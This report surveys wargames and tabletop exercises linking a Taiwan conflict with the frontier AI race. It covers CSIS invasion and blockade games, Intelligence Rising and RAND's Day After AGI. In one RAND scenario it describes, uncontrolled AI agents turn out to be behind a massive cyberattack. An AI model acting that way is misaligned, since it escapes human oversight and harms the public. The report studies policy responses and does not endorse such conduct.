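# Wargames and tabletop exercises that combine a Taiwan conflict with frontier AI development

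## What these exercises are and which questions they can answer

In wargames and tabletop exercises, people play governments, armed forces or companies and decide what to do in an invented crisis. Militaries and think tanks have used them for years to study a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Since the late 2010s, researchers who worry about the risks of artificial intelligence have also used them to study a race between states and companies to build very capable AI.

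A Taiwan conflict and frontier AI development are linked by chips and by the governments involved. Taiwan produces the world's most advanced semiconductors (Chao and Bresnick, *Taiwan's Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense*, 2026), and frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, needs such chips in huge numbers. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treat the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, as chiefly a contest between the United States and China, which are also the two powers most likely to fight over Taiwan. So a war could slow AI development, and fear of losing the AI race could become a reason for war. Crisis coupling is the degree to which a Taiwan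 crisis changes the course of AI development and its governance, or the reverse.

Most published games model either the war or the AI race in detail and reduce the other to a single event, such as a blockade that removes some of a team's research capacity. This simplification makes sense for a designer who cares about only one of the subjects, but these games are of little use for studying how the war and the AI race affect each other.

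### The basic terms

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) says that no definition of "wargame" is generally accepted. NATO's definition requires only a simulated military operation with rules and data. The handbook prefers a definition in which players' decisions both shape events and respond to them, which fits better when much of the action is diplomatic or commercial. A wargame in this sense is a simulated conflict in which people make those decisions for opposing sides. A tabletop exercise is shorter and consists mostly of discussion, with participants responding to a scenario, often in one sitting.

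The label on a published exercise is a poor guide to whether it is a wargame or a tabletop exercise, because many organizers use the terms interchangeably, as does *The Art of War(games)* (Breeze 2025), a survey of public games about a US-China war. A better test is whether players' decisions have lasting consequences in the game. In Breeze's example, a player moves a ship, the enemy sinks it, and the player has to do without it for the rest of the game.

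*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario from the Day After AGI exercises at RAND, an American research organization. Participants play senior US officials advising the president on a massive cyberattack. In the second turn, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are behind it. Every group gets this news, whatever it recommended in the first turn. The exercise is good evidence about what officials would want to know and what they would argue over, but weak evidence about how an adversary would respond to them, because nobody plays the adversary.

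A run is one complete playing of a game or exercise (some reports say "iteration"). Smith and colleagues draw on four runs of their cyberattack scenario, each with different people. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a single run can show that an outcome is plausible but never that it is probable. It says that several runs, with different players or starting conditions, support firmer conclusions.

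Adjudication means deciding the result of the players' actions. If a Chinese landing force tries to reach a beach, for example, rigid adjudication uses fixed rules and perhaps dice to determine how many ships get through. Under free adjudication, an umpire decides from experience. Semi-rigid adjudication starts with the rules but lets the umpire overrule them. Under consensual adjudication, the players and umpires agree on the result. Large games often have a "white cell", a group whose only job is to adjudicate.

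The adjudicator can decide the outcome of a wargame. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military game that cost $250 million, the general commanding the enemy force sank 19 American ships in the first ten minutes. According to Breeze, the adjudicator ruled that the attack "wouldn't have happened" and refloated the ships. The adjudicator also restricted what the enemy force could do, and the American side then won as planned.

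A game that covers both Taiwan and AI is harder to adjudicate than one about Taiwan alone. Designers can build a table of missile hits from operational data, but nobody has data on what a country gains by reaching AGI six months early, so someone has to use their judgment, and people judge differently. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 runs of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the AI race, in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. They acknowledge that its facilitators varied in how they settled matters such as the safety of an advanced AI system.

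The facilitator leads a run and often adjudicates it. In the RAND exercises, the facilitator also plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting.

An inject is an event that the organizers, not the players, introduce. AsiaOne's *Inside Taiwan's nightmare scenario* (2026) describes an exercise made up largely of injects. The organizers confronted more than 370 Taiwanese officials with a Chinese blockade, a strong earthquake, hijacked television broadcasts, sabotage and a run on the banks, and then with a full invasion. Injects can show how people respond to an event, but not that the event is likely, because the organizers chose it. Readers of a report in which "China blockaded Taiwan" therefore need to know whether a China team chose the blockade or the organizers announced it.

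### Three ways the crises could affect each other

In **the supply channel**, a conflict cuts the supply of chips and therefore of compute, the computing power available to train and run AI systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in some runs of Intelligence Rising, China blockaded Taiwan's chip exports, AI research at the US companies slowed, and the American response lowered the game's score for global stability. The facilitators' general impression was that such disruptions slow AI progress without stopping it. That impression deserves some caution because the facilitators also decided how much a blockade slowed the players.

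An exercise could ask two questions about a halt in chip exports from Taiwan: how far AI development would slow in each country, and what governments and companies would do with the compute they still have. Only the second suits a game well. A national security game designer cautions in War on the Rocks that games cannot credibly predict how a new weapon will perform or what a platform will cost in detail, and recommends combining them with modeling. The number of months of chip output lost seems to be a similar kind of quantity, so a model should supply it, and the players can then compete over the remaining compute.

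In **the motive channel**, the AI race changes a state's reasons to use force, through fear or ambition. In a Paris run of Intelligence Rising described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the US team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

But the moderator said this before the China team had decided anything. TIME also reports that the designers believe immensely powerful AI will arrive within a few years and is very likely to be dangerous, and that they built this view into the rules. The Paris episode therefore illustrates the motive channel but doesn't test it. The players' own behavior is somewhat better evidence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that compute was the leading factor in what China did about Taiwan in about a third of their most recent games.

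These exercises should hold the military balance fixed and test whether a China team that is losing the AI race uses force sooner, or for different goals, than one that is level.

In **the attention channel**, a crisis takes up the time, trust and contacts that institutions need for AI governance. There are fewer published examples of this channel, and the clearest is an analogy. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a September 2025 exercise in Warsaw, which the organizers adapted from a tabletop exercise about fast AI progress. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement took part, and the aim was to test strategies for animal welfare. Escalation between the United States and China kept pushing that aim aside, and an agreement to pause AI development soon collapsed. The write-up mentions no Taiwan crisis, and the neglected issue was mostly animal welfare rather than AI governance,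 but the exercise illustrates how the threat of war can draw attention away from the agenda people arrived with.

Intelligence Rising has a rule that produces something similar. Each team gets two policy actions a turn, which its designers call an "attention economy". A US team that uses one on a blockade has one left for everything else, including AI safety. The facilitators also saw governments act firmly on AI safety early in a game and then drift to other goals, sometimes with no war to distract them. A designer who wants to attribute such drift to a Taiwan conflict therefore has to rule out the possibility that it would have happened anyway.

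The question for an exercise might be which decisions officials put off when they must handle a blockade and an AI accident in the same week, and whether they keep open the contacts with Beijing that an AI agreement would need.

### Kinds of game and what they cost

Gruetzemacher and colleagues divide games by length into decision games, tabletop exercises and multi-day wargames. In a decision game, participants read a prompt, say what they would do, and answer the facilitator's questions about why. Their choices usually don't affect what comes next, so there is little or nothing to adjudicate. A decision game takes one or two hours and loses little when played online, so it is an easy way to find out which scenarios deserve a longer game.

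A tabletop exercise adds consequences, or at least a second turn, and one facilitator can often run it. RAND deliberately kept its version light, with no preparation for participants, so that it could repeat the exercise with many kinds of people. Girven, writing for the RAND team, reports 52 iterations drawn from nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people in each two-hour session.

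A multi-day wargame takes months to plan, sometimes more than a year, and needs a staff of adjudicators and note-takers, but it produces detailed results. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of a 1905 British Army game that simulated a war between Germany and France and ran for five months. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game, only 22 ships were operating by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. A two-hour discussion would not have revealed this, because it required tracking the number of ships in operation.

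Preparation can be much quicker if a suitable game already exists. On the morning that Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the US Joint Staff called the designer of a commercial board game about the Gulf, and a modified version was in play by three that afternoon. No comparable game seems to exist for a war over Taiwan during an AI race, so the first designer will probably need the full preparation time.

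Published exercises give a rough idea of what running one requires. The figures for Intelligence Rising come from the *Intelligence Rising* page of CSER, the Cambridge research center that helped develop it. Those for the longest game come from Domino Theory's *War Game Tests Regional Security With U.S. and Japan Involvement*.

| Exercise | Subject | Playing time | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day After AGI (Smith and colleagues) | US response to an AI emergency | 2 hours | 10 to 16 |
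| AGI × Animals (Sentient Futures) | Animal welfare during an AI race | 3 hours | 19 |
| Intelligence Rising (CSER) | AI race between states and companies | About 4 hours | 4 to 12 |
| 2030 invasion game (Domino Theory) | Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 2 days | 19 |

The two-day game had no more players than the three-hour one, but its players were former senior American, Japanese and Taiwanese officers, who are hard to get for two days. At eight hours a day, five two-day games of that size would take more player hours than RAND counted across all 52 of its sessions.

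Length is only one choice. The other is what sort of knowledge the designer is after, and here the usual reference is a 2020 typology by Elizabeth Bartels, a specialist in games for policy. In the summary by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, it has four types:

- System exploration draws out experts' mental models of a problem and of how it may develop.
- Alternative conditions compares games with different decision-making environments, to see how the conditions influence the decisions.
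- Innovation looks for options that break with the status quo.
- Evaluation judges what players do against a standard.

All four are ways of gathering information, but many exercises have another purpose. An article in Lawfare lists teaching, exploration and analysis as the main uses of wargaming. Intelligence Rising is primarily a teaching game, and its moderator told TIME that he hoped players would leave with a more visceral sense of how fast things can go wrong. A game can do that very well and still be a poor way to measure anything. Its record still has some value, but any findings are a by-product of the teaching.

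### Matching the questions to the games

War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises that broad questions tend to produce areas for later analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses. "How would a Taiwan war affect AI?" is a broad question. The three channels narrow it, and they call for rather different games.

The motive question requires an alternative conditions game. The designer gives every group the same crisis and the same forces, tells half of the China teams that they trail badly in AI and the other half that they are level, and compares what they do. One pair of runs would show very little, since different players make different choices from identical positions and chance adds more variation. The designer therefore needs many runs, which means using a short format, probably a tabletop exercise of two to four hours, and accepting a crude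 simulation of the war. A decision game would be even easier to repeat, but the China team would never face an American response and may find force too easy to choose.

The rules also must not determine the answer in advance. If the facilitator raises the odds of invasion whenever China falls behind, the comparison only reflects the facilitator's assumption.

A short tabletop exercise suits the attention question, with one set of officials and two injects, a blockade and an AI accident. *Rehearsing the Future*, an essay on tabletop exercises about risk, includes time pressure in its basic definition of the format. Two hours will leave any group short of attention, even without a blockade, so some groups should get only the AI accident. The difference between the groups then shows what the Taiwan crisis displaced. Bartels's evaluation type helps with the scoring. Before the game, the designer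 writes down what a competent government should do about the accident, and note-takers record which of those things each group does. Trust between governments is harder to study this way because it erodes over months, and in one afternoon the facilitator can do little more than announce that it has gone.

The supply question takes the most resources to answer. The damage from lost chip production builds up slowly, but Breeze found no public wargame of a US-China war lasting longer than 30 days. A designer could begin with system exploration, asking chip and AI specialists what a shortage would affect and in what order. The next step would be a multi-day wargame with turns that cover months, using a model of chip supply to calculate the numbers between turns. The designer could add innovation games if the sponsor wants a remedy, such as a way to share scarce compute among allies or an AI agreement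 that could survive a blockade.

None of these designs would produce a forecast. The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargames, sees their value in the behavior and choices that lead to an outcome. In a combined exercise, a record of why the China team acted when it did is therefore more useful than a count of how often it invaded.

### Three groups of published exercises

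The largest group consists of **war games without AI development**. It includes the invasion game run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the two-day game of a war in 2030, which opened with a phase of Chinese intimidation. Some exercises in the group stay below the level of open war. *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on one about cyberattacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without setting off a military conflict. The games in this group are the best source on ships, missiles and blockades. They can help answer the supply question if someone works out afterwards how the war affected the supply of chips, but they are of little use on motive, because no player is ahead or behind in AI.

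In **AI race games**, Taiwan is one possible move among many. The best documented of these games is Intelligence Rising. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that states in the game sometimes resort to military action when they think they are falling behind, and that its developers have grown more worried about this over time. Only this group of exercises provides direct evidence on motive, because the players themselves can connect the race to the war. But the games model the war in little detail. An invasion that would take two days to play in another exercise may be resolved by one action and a roll of the dice.

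The remaining group consists of **Taiwan crisis games in which AI is a tool or a player**. AI was a tool in a tabletop exercise that CSIS hosted for members of Congress in July 2026. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the members weighing responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. *Artificial Instinct* (National Security Institute, 2024) covers a December 2024 Taiwan Strait game in which AI was a player, comparing a human National Security Council with an AI one. The humans kept raising the stakes and signaling that they would confront China, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. This is informative about AI advice in a crisis, but a game can include a very capable AI without covering whether the crisis would change who builds the next generation of AI.

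RAND's Day After AGI exercises don't fit neatly into any of the groups. In the cyberattack scenario, only American officials take part, and China is one of several suspects. But the format already presents busy officials with an AI emergency and records what they ask for. Adding a blockade of Taiwan for half of the groups of players would be a small change, and would make the exercise a fairly direct test of the attention channel.

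## Modeling an invasion of Taiwan

A designer who needs a credible war for an AI exercise will probably borrow an existing scenario, and the CSIS invasion game is the obvious source. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham 2023) describes the game's rules, its assumptions and the results of 24 runs. The game was designed to examine whether a Chinese invasion in 2026 would succeed, which assumptions most affect the outcome, and what losses each side would suffer. The invasion failed in most runs, with heavy losses on all sides.

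The game doesn't include an AI race, but it is still useful for a combined exercise. It shows how to replace an umpire's opinion with rules, and its runs give some idea of how long the fighting might last and where on the island it would happen.

### One turn of the game

The players command armed forces and make no political decisions. Before each run, the organizers decide questions such as whether Japan will fight, and they always assume that China has chosen to invade. Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* describes an August 2022 session with two maps of the Pacific in one room, one showing the American forces and the other the Chinese view of the conflict, and a map of Taiwan in another.

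Each hexagon on the Pacific map is about 600 kilometers across. Hexagons on the Taiwan map are 30 kilometers across, because infantry moves much more slowly than ships and aircraft. More than 2,500 counters represent the forces, and each may stand for 24 fighters, 12 bombers, 4 submarines or a task force of warships.

Each turn covers three and a half days of war and begins with China firing its ground-launched missiles, mostly at American and Japanese ships and air bases. The organizers worked out China's opening bombardment of Taiwan in advance to save time, and in every run it destroys most of Taiwan's navy and cripples its air force.

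Players also give orders to their aircraft and ships. An American player might send bombers to fire at the invasion fleet, keep fighters on patrol near Taiwan and order submarines into the strait. A player can also use up a cyberattack, for example to cut the power at some Chinese ports, which lowers the amount China can ship by 20 percent for that turn. Orders stand for half a week, so a player whose attack fails on the first day can't change the plan on the second.

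The umpires resolve the fighting with dice, tables and computer programs, following a 70-page rulebook. A warship at 30 knots could cross the whole map in one turn, but in a real war the enemy would notice and shoot at it on the way, so the umpires have to resolve events in an order that gives the enemy that chance.

For the landing, the umpires work out how many tons China's surviving ships can carry across the strait that turn. Each battalion takes up tonnage according to its type. Supplies for the troops already ashore also take up tonnage, so China has less room for new battalions as it lands more troops and loses more ships. The players then move and fight on the Taiwan map.

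Cancian and colleagues chose this turn length so that a group could play through several weeks of war in a day. Most games lasted about six turns, or three simulated weeks. Running 24 games would have been impractical if each had taken several days.

### Where the rules come from

This is close to rigid adjudication. The umpires use judgment only when players do something plausible that the rules don't cover. The rules therefore determine most outcomes, and the designers derived them in two ways.

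One is **the method of history**, which takes numbers from a similar operation in the past. To estimate how fast China could unload an invasion fleet, Cancian and colleagues used the rates that American forces achieved late in the Second World War, in Normandy and at Okinawa. They mention that the British at Gallipoli in 1915 landed at most 400 tons of supplies a day, about one fiftieth of China's initial capacity in the game. That allows a rough reconstruction:

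- China's initial capacity per day: 400 × 50 = 20,000 tons
- Capacity per turn: 20,000 × 3.5 = 70,000 tons
- Capacity per turn at the rate the British managed in the Falklands in 1982, which was 30 percent lower: 70,000 × 0.7 = 49,000 tons

Choosing one historical case over the other changes the rate by about 21,000 tons a turn. The American rate is fairly generous to China, because the Americans reached it only after years of landings and China has no such experience. But China would have helicopters and modern amphibious vehicles. The designers used the higher rate in their standard scenario and tried the lower one as a variation.

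The other is **the method of Pks**, where Pk means "probability of kill". It starts from the performance of individual weapons and builds up to the result of a battle. Suppose that China fires a supersonic missile at an American ship. The designers estimate that 85 percent of such missiles launch and fly properly. The ship fires two interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of success, so both miss in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of cases. Of the missiles that get past them, 90 percent find their target, and the ship's jamming and last-ditch defenses stop all but 30 percent of those. The chance of a hit is then:

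0.85 × 0.09 × 0.90 × 0.30 ≈ 0.02

That is about half a hit from a salvo of 25 missiles. But the designers also give the attacker and the defender each a 5 percent chance of making a disastrous mistake, such as the attacker aiming at the wrong place. The defender's mistakes make a big difference because a crew that reacts too late loses much of its protection.

In the finished rule, the umpire rolls a 20-sided die for each salvo. A roll of 1 to 6 means no hits, 7 to 13 one hit, 14 to 17 two hits, and 18 or 19 three hits. A 20 destroys the whole group of ships. The chance of at least one hit is therefore 70 percent, compared with about 40 percent from the multiplication alone.

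In the designers' example, 24 Chinese bombers launch four salvoes at two destroyers and a cruiser. The umpire rolls 13, 3, 15 and 2, which gives one, zero, two and zero hits. Each ship takes one of the three hits, which puts the whole group out of the war.

Estimates based on history reflect confusion and fatigue, but they need a good precedent, and it is easy to pick a bad one. For example, the speed of tanks crossing a plain is little help in predicting how fast infantry will fight through a city. Estimates based on probabilities can account for a new weapon, but they leave out morale and everything else that goes wrong in combat.

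### What happened in the 24 runs

The team identified 25 uncertain assumptions. Even two options for each would give about 33.5 million combinations, so the team built a base scenario from the most likely values and then changed several assumptions at a time. In the base scenario, Taiwan resists, the United States fights from the start and can use its bases in Japan, and Japan joins in once China attacks those bases or Japanese territory. In The Business Standard's interview *US could defend Taiwan from China*, CSIS said that many former Japanese officials and outside experts were comfortable with the assumptions about Japan.

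The team scored each run by whether Taiwan would remain autonomous. The losses below are averages.

| Scenario | Runs | Result | US losses | Japanese losses | Chinese losses | War time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 2 Chinese defeats, 1 stalemate | 270 aircraft, 17 ships | 112 aircraft, 26 ships | 155 aircraft, 138 ships | 14 days |
| Pessimistic | 18 | 4 Chinese defeats, 14 stalemates | 484 aircraft, 14 ships | 161 aircraft, 14 ships | 327 aircraft, 113 ships | 21 days |
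| Optimistic | 2 | 2 Chinese defeats | 200 aircraft, 8 ships | 90 aircraft, 16 ships | 18 aircraft, 129 ships | 7 days |
| Taiwan stands alone | 1 | Chinese victory | None | None | 34 ships in the first 10 days | 70 days |

In the base runs, China got about 37 battalions ashore but could not keep them supplied. China lost 90 percent of its large amphibious ships to missiles from aircraft, submarines and Taiwan's coast, and the 30,000 troops left at the end held about 7 percent of the island. The United States lost two aircraft carriers in every base run, and Taiwan lost all 26 of its frigates and destroyers and about half of its operational air force. Naval News' *CSIS Wargame* puts the American dead at about 3,000 in three weeks.

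About 90 percent of the aircraft that the United States, Japan and Taiwan lost were hit on the ground by Chinese missiles, so the quality of pilots and fighters made little difference.

The pessimistic runs depend heavily on the assumption that one missile, the JASSM-ER, can't hit a moving ship. The United States has a purpose-built long-range anti-ship missile, the LRASM, but the designers expected it to have only about 450 in 2026, and it used them all within a week in every base run. They expected it to also have about 3,650 JASSM-ERs, a related missile for attacking targets on land. Public documents don't make clear whether the JASSM-ER can hit a moving ship. The designers assumed in the base scenario that it can, to a limited extent, and in all 18 pessimistic runs that it can't.

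Most of these runs also included other conditions unfavorable to Taiwan, such as late American mobilization or a slow Taiwanese response. None ended in a clear Chinese success, but 14 of the 18 were undecided when play stopped. The team judged that 3 of those 14 were trending toward China, 7 were trending against it, and 4 could go either way.

When Taiwan fought alone, it lost, but China needed ten weeks to reach the presidential palace and suffered about 70,000 casualties on land. The team called a more extreme group of scenarios "Ragnarok". Cancian and colleagues write that two runs continued until China had conquered the whole island. One was "Taiwan stands alone", and since no base, pessimistic or optimistic run ended in a Chinese victory, the other was presumably a Ragnarok run. The other groups already add up to the official total of 24, so that total seems to exclude Ragnarok.

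The team chose which assumptions to vary and how often, so the proportions in the table are not odds. The four conditions for a successful defense are more useful. Taiwan has to resist. The United States has to join within days and with its full force, because China can cut the island off for weeks or months, which would prevent anyone from sending in weapons as they have to Ukraine. American aircraft need to use the bases in Japan, because they have few other places to fly from. The United States also needs enough long-range anti-ship missiles to sink the Chinese fleet from a safe distance.

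Players' choices also affected the results. In one run, the Chinese player tried to defend China's coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the whole invasion fleet in the first turn. Other Chinese players did much better with different plans.

### Why classified games seem to go worse

These results look better for the United States than those officials have described from the Pentagon's own games. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that in one game an aggressive China team "just ran rings around us". Air Force general Clinton Hinote said his service was losing its games, and losing them faster over time. David Ochmanek, a senior RAND analyst, said in 2019 that the United States was badly beaten in "our games" against Russia and China.

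Cancian and colleagues doubt that such remarks contradict their findings. The officials rarely say when the war takes place or what the game assumes. The Pentagon often sets its games 20 years ahead to help decide which weapons to buy, and it often picks unusually hard cases to find the limits of its forces. "Losing" may also mean heavy losses rather than the fall of Taiwan. By that standard, a CSIS run with losses of two carriers and 270 aircraft could also count as a defeat. Cancian and colleagues also say that many of the reported results support programs that the agency running the game wants.

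This account is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, for the same reason they can't check the games themselves. The games probably differ in how they treat cyberattacks. Hyten said that the American side lost access to its networks almost immediately, while the CSIS rules exclude cyberattacks on military command systems as beyond the project's scope. A combined exercise may well include AI systems that are very good at hacking, in which case it can't use the CSIS results unchanged.

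The CSIS game's designers used only public information, and they defend this choice by arguing that secret data is not always better. Before one air-to-air missile was first used in Vietnam, classified US Air Force tests suggested that it would hit 92 percent of the time, but analysis after the war found a hit rate of 13 percent. Before the 1991 Gulf War, classified models predicted 20,000 to 30,000 casualties, while some outside analysts who drew on Israel's Six-Day War predicted fewer and were more accurate.

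These examples show that restricted data can be wrong, partly because few people get to test it, but public data may also be wrong about a war between the United States and China, which has no close precedent. The CSIS game is also not completely open. One of its authors has a security clearance, so some of the models must stay private until officials review them.

### Other invasion games and RAND's work

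The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, ran the closest comparable game in January 2023. Taipei Times (2023) reports that nearly 30 people took part over four days, including retired Japanese officers and researchers from both countries. Their scenario was also an amphibious invasion set in 2026, and the invasion failed after two weeks.

The losses were similar to those in the CSIS base runs. China lost 156 warships, including two carriers. *War game shows US, Japan rolling back Taiwan invasion* (Dancel, 2023) reports that the United States lost up to 19 ships and about 400 aircraft, with close to 11,000 soldiers killed or wounded, and that China suffered more than 40,000 casualties. Japan lost 15 ships and 144 aircraft, according to EurAsian Times' *China Would ‘Shoot Down’ Dozens Of F-35 Fighters, Over 400 Warplanes*.

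The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Table Top Exercise (TTX) on the Taiwan Strait Crisis* (2024) says that American researchers developed the scenario. The game's turns also lasted three and a half days, as in the CSIS game, which suggests that the rules may be related. Two games with similar rules will tend to agree even if the rules are wrong, so the Japanese game should not be treated as independent confirmation of the CSIS result. It does add a different group of players, who also failed to find a way for China to win.

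RAND's influence on the public games is partly indirect. In 2015 it published *The U.S.-China Military Scorecard*, whose lead author, Eric Heginbotham, later helped design the CSIS game. The scorecard compared American and Chinese forces in ten areas but did not combine them into one war, and it recommended a unified model as the next step. The CSIS game is more or less that next step, and it draws on the scorecard to determine, for example, how many fighters each side can keep in the air near Taiwan. The scorecard itself is not a wargame, because nobody makes decisions in it. Ochmanek's remark is about games, but it gives no scenario, date or number of runs, so it cannot be compared with the CSIS figures.

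In a more recent game, held at Syracuse University in August 2025, 25 experts spent two days planning an invasion of Taiwan from China's side. According to War on the Rocks' *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China’s Perspective* (2025), the result called into question the scenarios that dominate American planning, in which China launches a massive landing and strikes American bases first.

The CSIS game can test only part of this. Its Chinese players had to invade, but they were free to leave the bases alone. In one of the three runs of the base scenario, the Chinese team attacked Guam but not Japan. CSIS has since run separate games on other kinds of conflict, including one on nuclear escalation and one on a blockade, which it ran 26 times, according to CSIS's *Report Launch*.

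### What the games say about chips and AI

The counters in the CSIS game represent aircraft, ships, submarines and ground forces, but none represents a chip plant, a data center or an AI company. The Pacific map shows how many aircraft each area can park or shelter and how many air defense units protect it. The players on Taiwan fight over ports, airports and cities.

The game also leaves out most new military uses of AI, because the designers allowed only capabilities that a country had already demonstrated or had concrete plans to field. Players often proposed imaginative cyber operations and new systems, but the umpires rejected them if the country had never demonstrated the capability. This rule keeps the game realistic for 2026, but it would exclude much of what makes a game about frontier AI interesting. Since 2026 is nearly over, anyone who reuses the game should also replace its forecasts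 of missile stocks and fleets with current figures.

The games also cover short periods of war. The longest pessimistic runs reached day 35, slightly past the 30-day limit that Breeze found in his survey, and only the run without American forces lasted ten weeks. A chip shortage would take months to affect AI development. Simulating a year of war at three and a half days a turn would take 104 turns, or more than 17 days of play at six turns a day.

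Cancian and colleagues write that the war devastates Taiwan's economy and leaves the island without electricity or basic services. This is a reasonable judgment about an island under bombardment and siege, but they didn't model it. No rule in the game tracks power stations, factories or trade, and the scoring deliberately excludes economic damage. They also warn that defeat could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, but Wang notes in *China unlikely to seize Taiwan in invasion* that the project didn't explore how the losses would affect Chinese politics.

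A "Chinese defeat" in the CSIS results therefore does not guarantee that Taiwan keeps exporting chips. Taiwan could win the war and still have no power, no working ports and no customers willing to send ships. In every run, China's navy surrounds the island at the start and stops ships and aircraft from reaching it. Chip supply may depend more on how long the siege and the repairs last than on who wins.

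Where Chinese forces land could also affect chip production. In the stalemates trending toward China, they held or were about to take Tainan, Kaohsiung and much of the southern third of the island. TSMC, the largest Taiwanese chipmaker, has some of its most advanced plants in Tainan. A designer could mark the plants on the CSIS ground map and see which end up behind Chinese lines or in the fighting. The rules would not determine whether a plant survives or how soon it could restart. The method of history might help with that, since earthquakes and power cuts have stopped chip plants before.

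Cancian and colleagues focused narrowly on military questions partly because earlier public games had dealt mostly with politics and escalation, and the games about military results were classified. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022), for example, ran a public game with the NBC program *Meet the Press*, but only once and with one set of players. Cancian and colleagues also argue that a debate about policy has to begin with whether Taiwan can be defended at all, because a war that China wins in a day calls for a different policy from one that lasts for weeks. If they had let experts debate each country's political decisions during play, or rolled dice for them, they would have lost control over the conditions they wanted to compare.

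They also warn against drawing conclusions about anything outside a game's scope. Heath (2023), a RAND researcher, makes a stronger version of this point in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*. Heath thinks combat games can reveal military problems, but that analysts should be wary of reusing them for questions about deterrence, escalation or how a war might end. Political and military questions need such different information that a game can hardly treat both rigorously.

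This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to add an AI race to the CSIS game, because whether China would attack because it is falling behind in AI is a political question that a detailed table of missile hits can't answer. Changing political conditions between runs, as CSIS does, partly addresses the problem. A designer could play the same invasion with and without a strict American ban on chip exports, or with one side's AI systems making its cyberattacks twice as effective, and compare the results to see how AI affects the fighting. Studying its effect on the decision to go to war requires a different game, in which the China team can choose not to invade.

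## Choosing how the conflict starts and how far it escalates

China can also put pressure on Taiwan without invading. Its coast guard could inspect ships and turn some back, describing this as law enforcement. Analysts usually call this a quarantine. A blockade, which tries to stop all traffic to and from the island, is an act of war. China could also bombard Taiwan and offer terms of surrender. Any war between China and the United States could turn nuclear.

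The choice matters for AI development because each kind of conflict damages different things at different speeds. A quarantine or blockade leaves the chip plants intact, but they may lose electricity within days or weeks. In an invasion, the plants could be caught in the fighting. In either case, the large American data centers would probably keep running on the chips they already have, but a nuclear exchange could damage them too. Diplomacy may fail well before a nuclear exchange. In one exercise, China cuts off all contact with Washington before Chinese and American forces have fired on each other.

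### Starting with a blockade

Cancian (2025), in *Lights Out*, describes 26 runs of a blockade game that CSIS set in 2028. China declares an exclusion zone around Taiwan and orders all ships entering it to stop at Chinese ports for inspection. The runs then differ in how much force each side uses:

| Level | China | Taiwan and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coast guard and militia board and seize merchant ships without opening fire | Taiwan keeps its forces in or near its own waters |
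| 2 | Submarines and mines attack merchant ships | Taiwan attacks Chinese forces that interfere with merchant ships |
| 3 | Missiles and other open force hit merchant ships and their escorts offshore | US forces join in, but only inside the exclusion zone |
| 4 | Attacks extend to Taiwan itself, US forces and potentially Japan | US forces also attack outside the zone, including the Chinese mainland |

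In 21 runs, the organizers fixed both levels in advance to see what would happen if neither side changed its behavior. In the other five, the teams chose their own levels.

Each turn covers a week, and the fixed runs last 20 weeks. After the players give their orders, one set of models calculates which merchant ships are available, a second calculates how much cargo gets through, and a third calculates how that cargo affects Taiwan's economy. Commercial ships carry the cargo only as far as Japan. Ships under Taiwanese or American control then take it through Japanese waters to Yonaguni, the last island in the chain, and dash the remaining 70 miles to Taiwan.

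Energy was Taiwan's main weakness, and food was not a problem. In every scenario, natural gas ran out in about 10 days. Without new supplies, coal ran out after 7 weeks and oil after 20.

The gas ran out just as fast when China used little force. Shipping experts unanimously told the project that commercial lines would obey China's notices, so normal trade would stop even if the coast guard never opened fire. A designer who starts with a quarantine because it seems mild should therefore expect a power shortage in the second week.

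The level of force had more effect on how well Taiwan could recover. Taiwan's own forces could defeat a coast guard operation, but they lost 40 percent of inbound ships to submarines and mines, even when the United States sent munitions. When American forces fought, convoys kept Taiwan supplied in most scenarios, but often with huge losses. CSIS presented one run at level 3 on both sides, in which electricity production fell to 35 percent of its peacetime level before the convoys restored it. Taiwan and the United States lost more than a hundred merchant ships, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and China's losses were comparable.

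Casualties were in the thousands even at lower levels of escalation. Cancian concludes that a blockade would be damaging and risky for China, and that both sides would be under constant pressure to escalate. The evidence for this pressure comes partly from the five free-play runs. The teams were reluctant to escalate, but in most of these runs they answered each apparent escalation with a small one of their own. Two runs became general wars, in which American missiles hit the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hit Guam and Japan.

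The free-play runs covered only five weeks, though. The gas ran out in that time but the coal did not, so no team had to decide whether to escalate after both were gone. The game also leaves out nuclear weapons, a Taiwanese surrender and the effects of a counter-blockade of China. A counter-blockade matters for AI because it could hurt Chinese technology companies while the blockade hurts everyone who buys chips from Taiwan.

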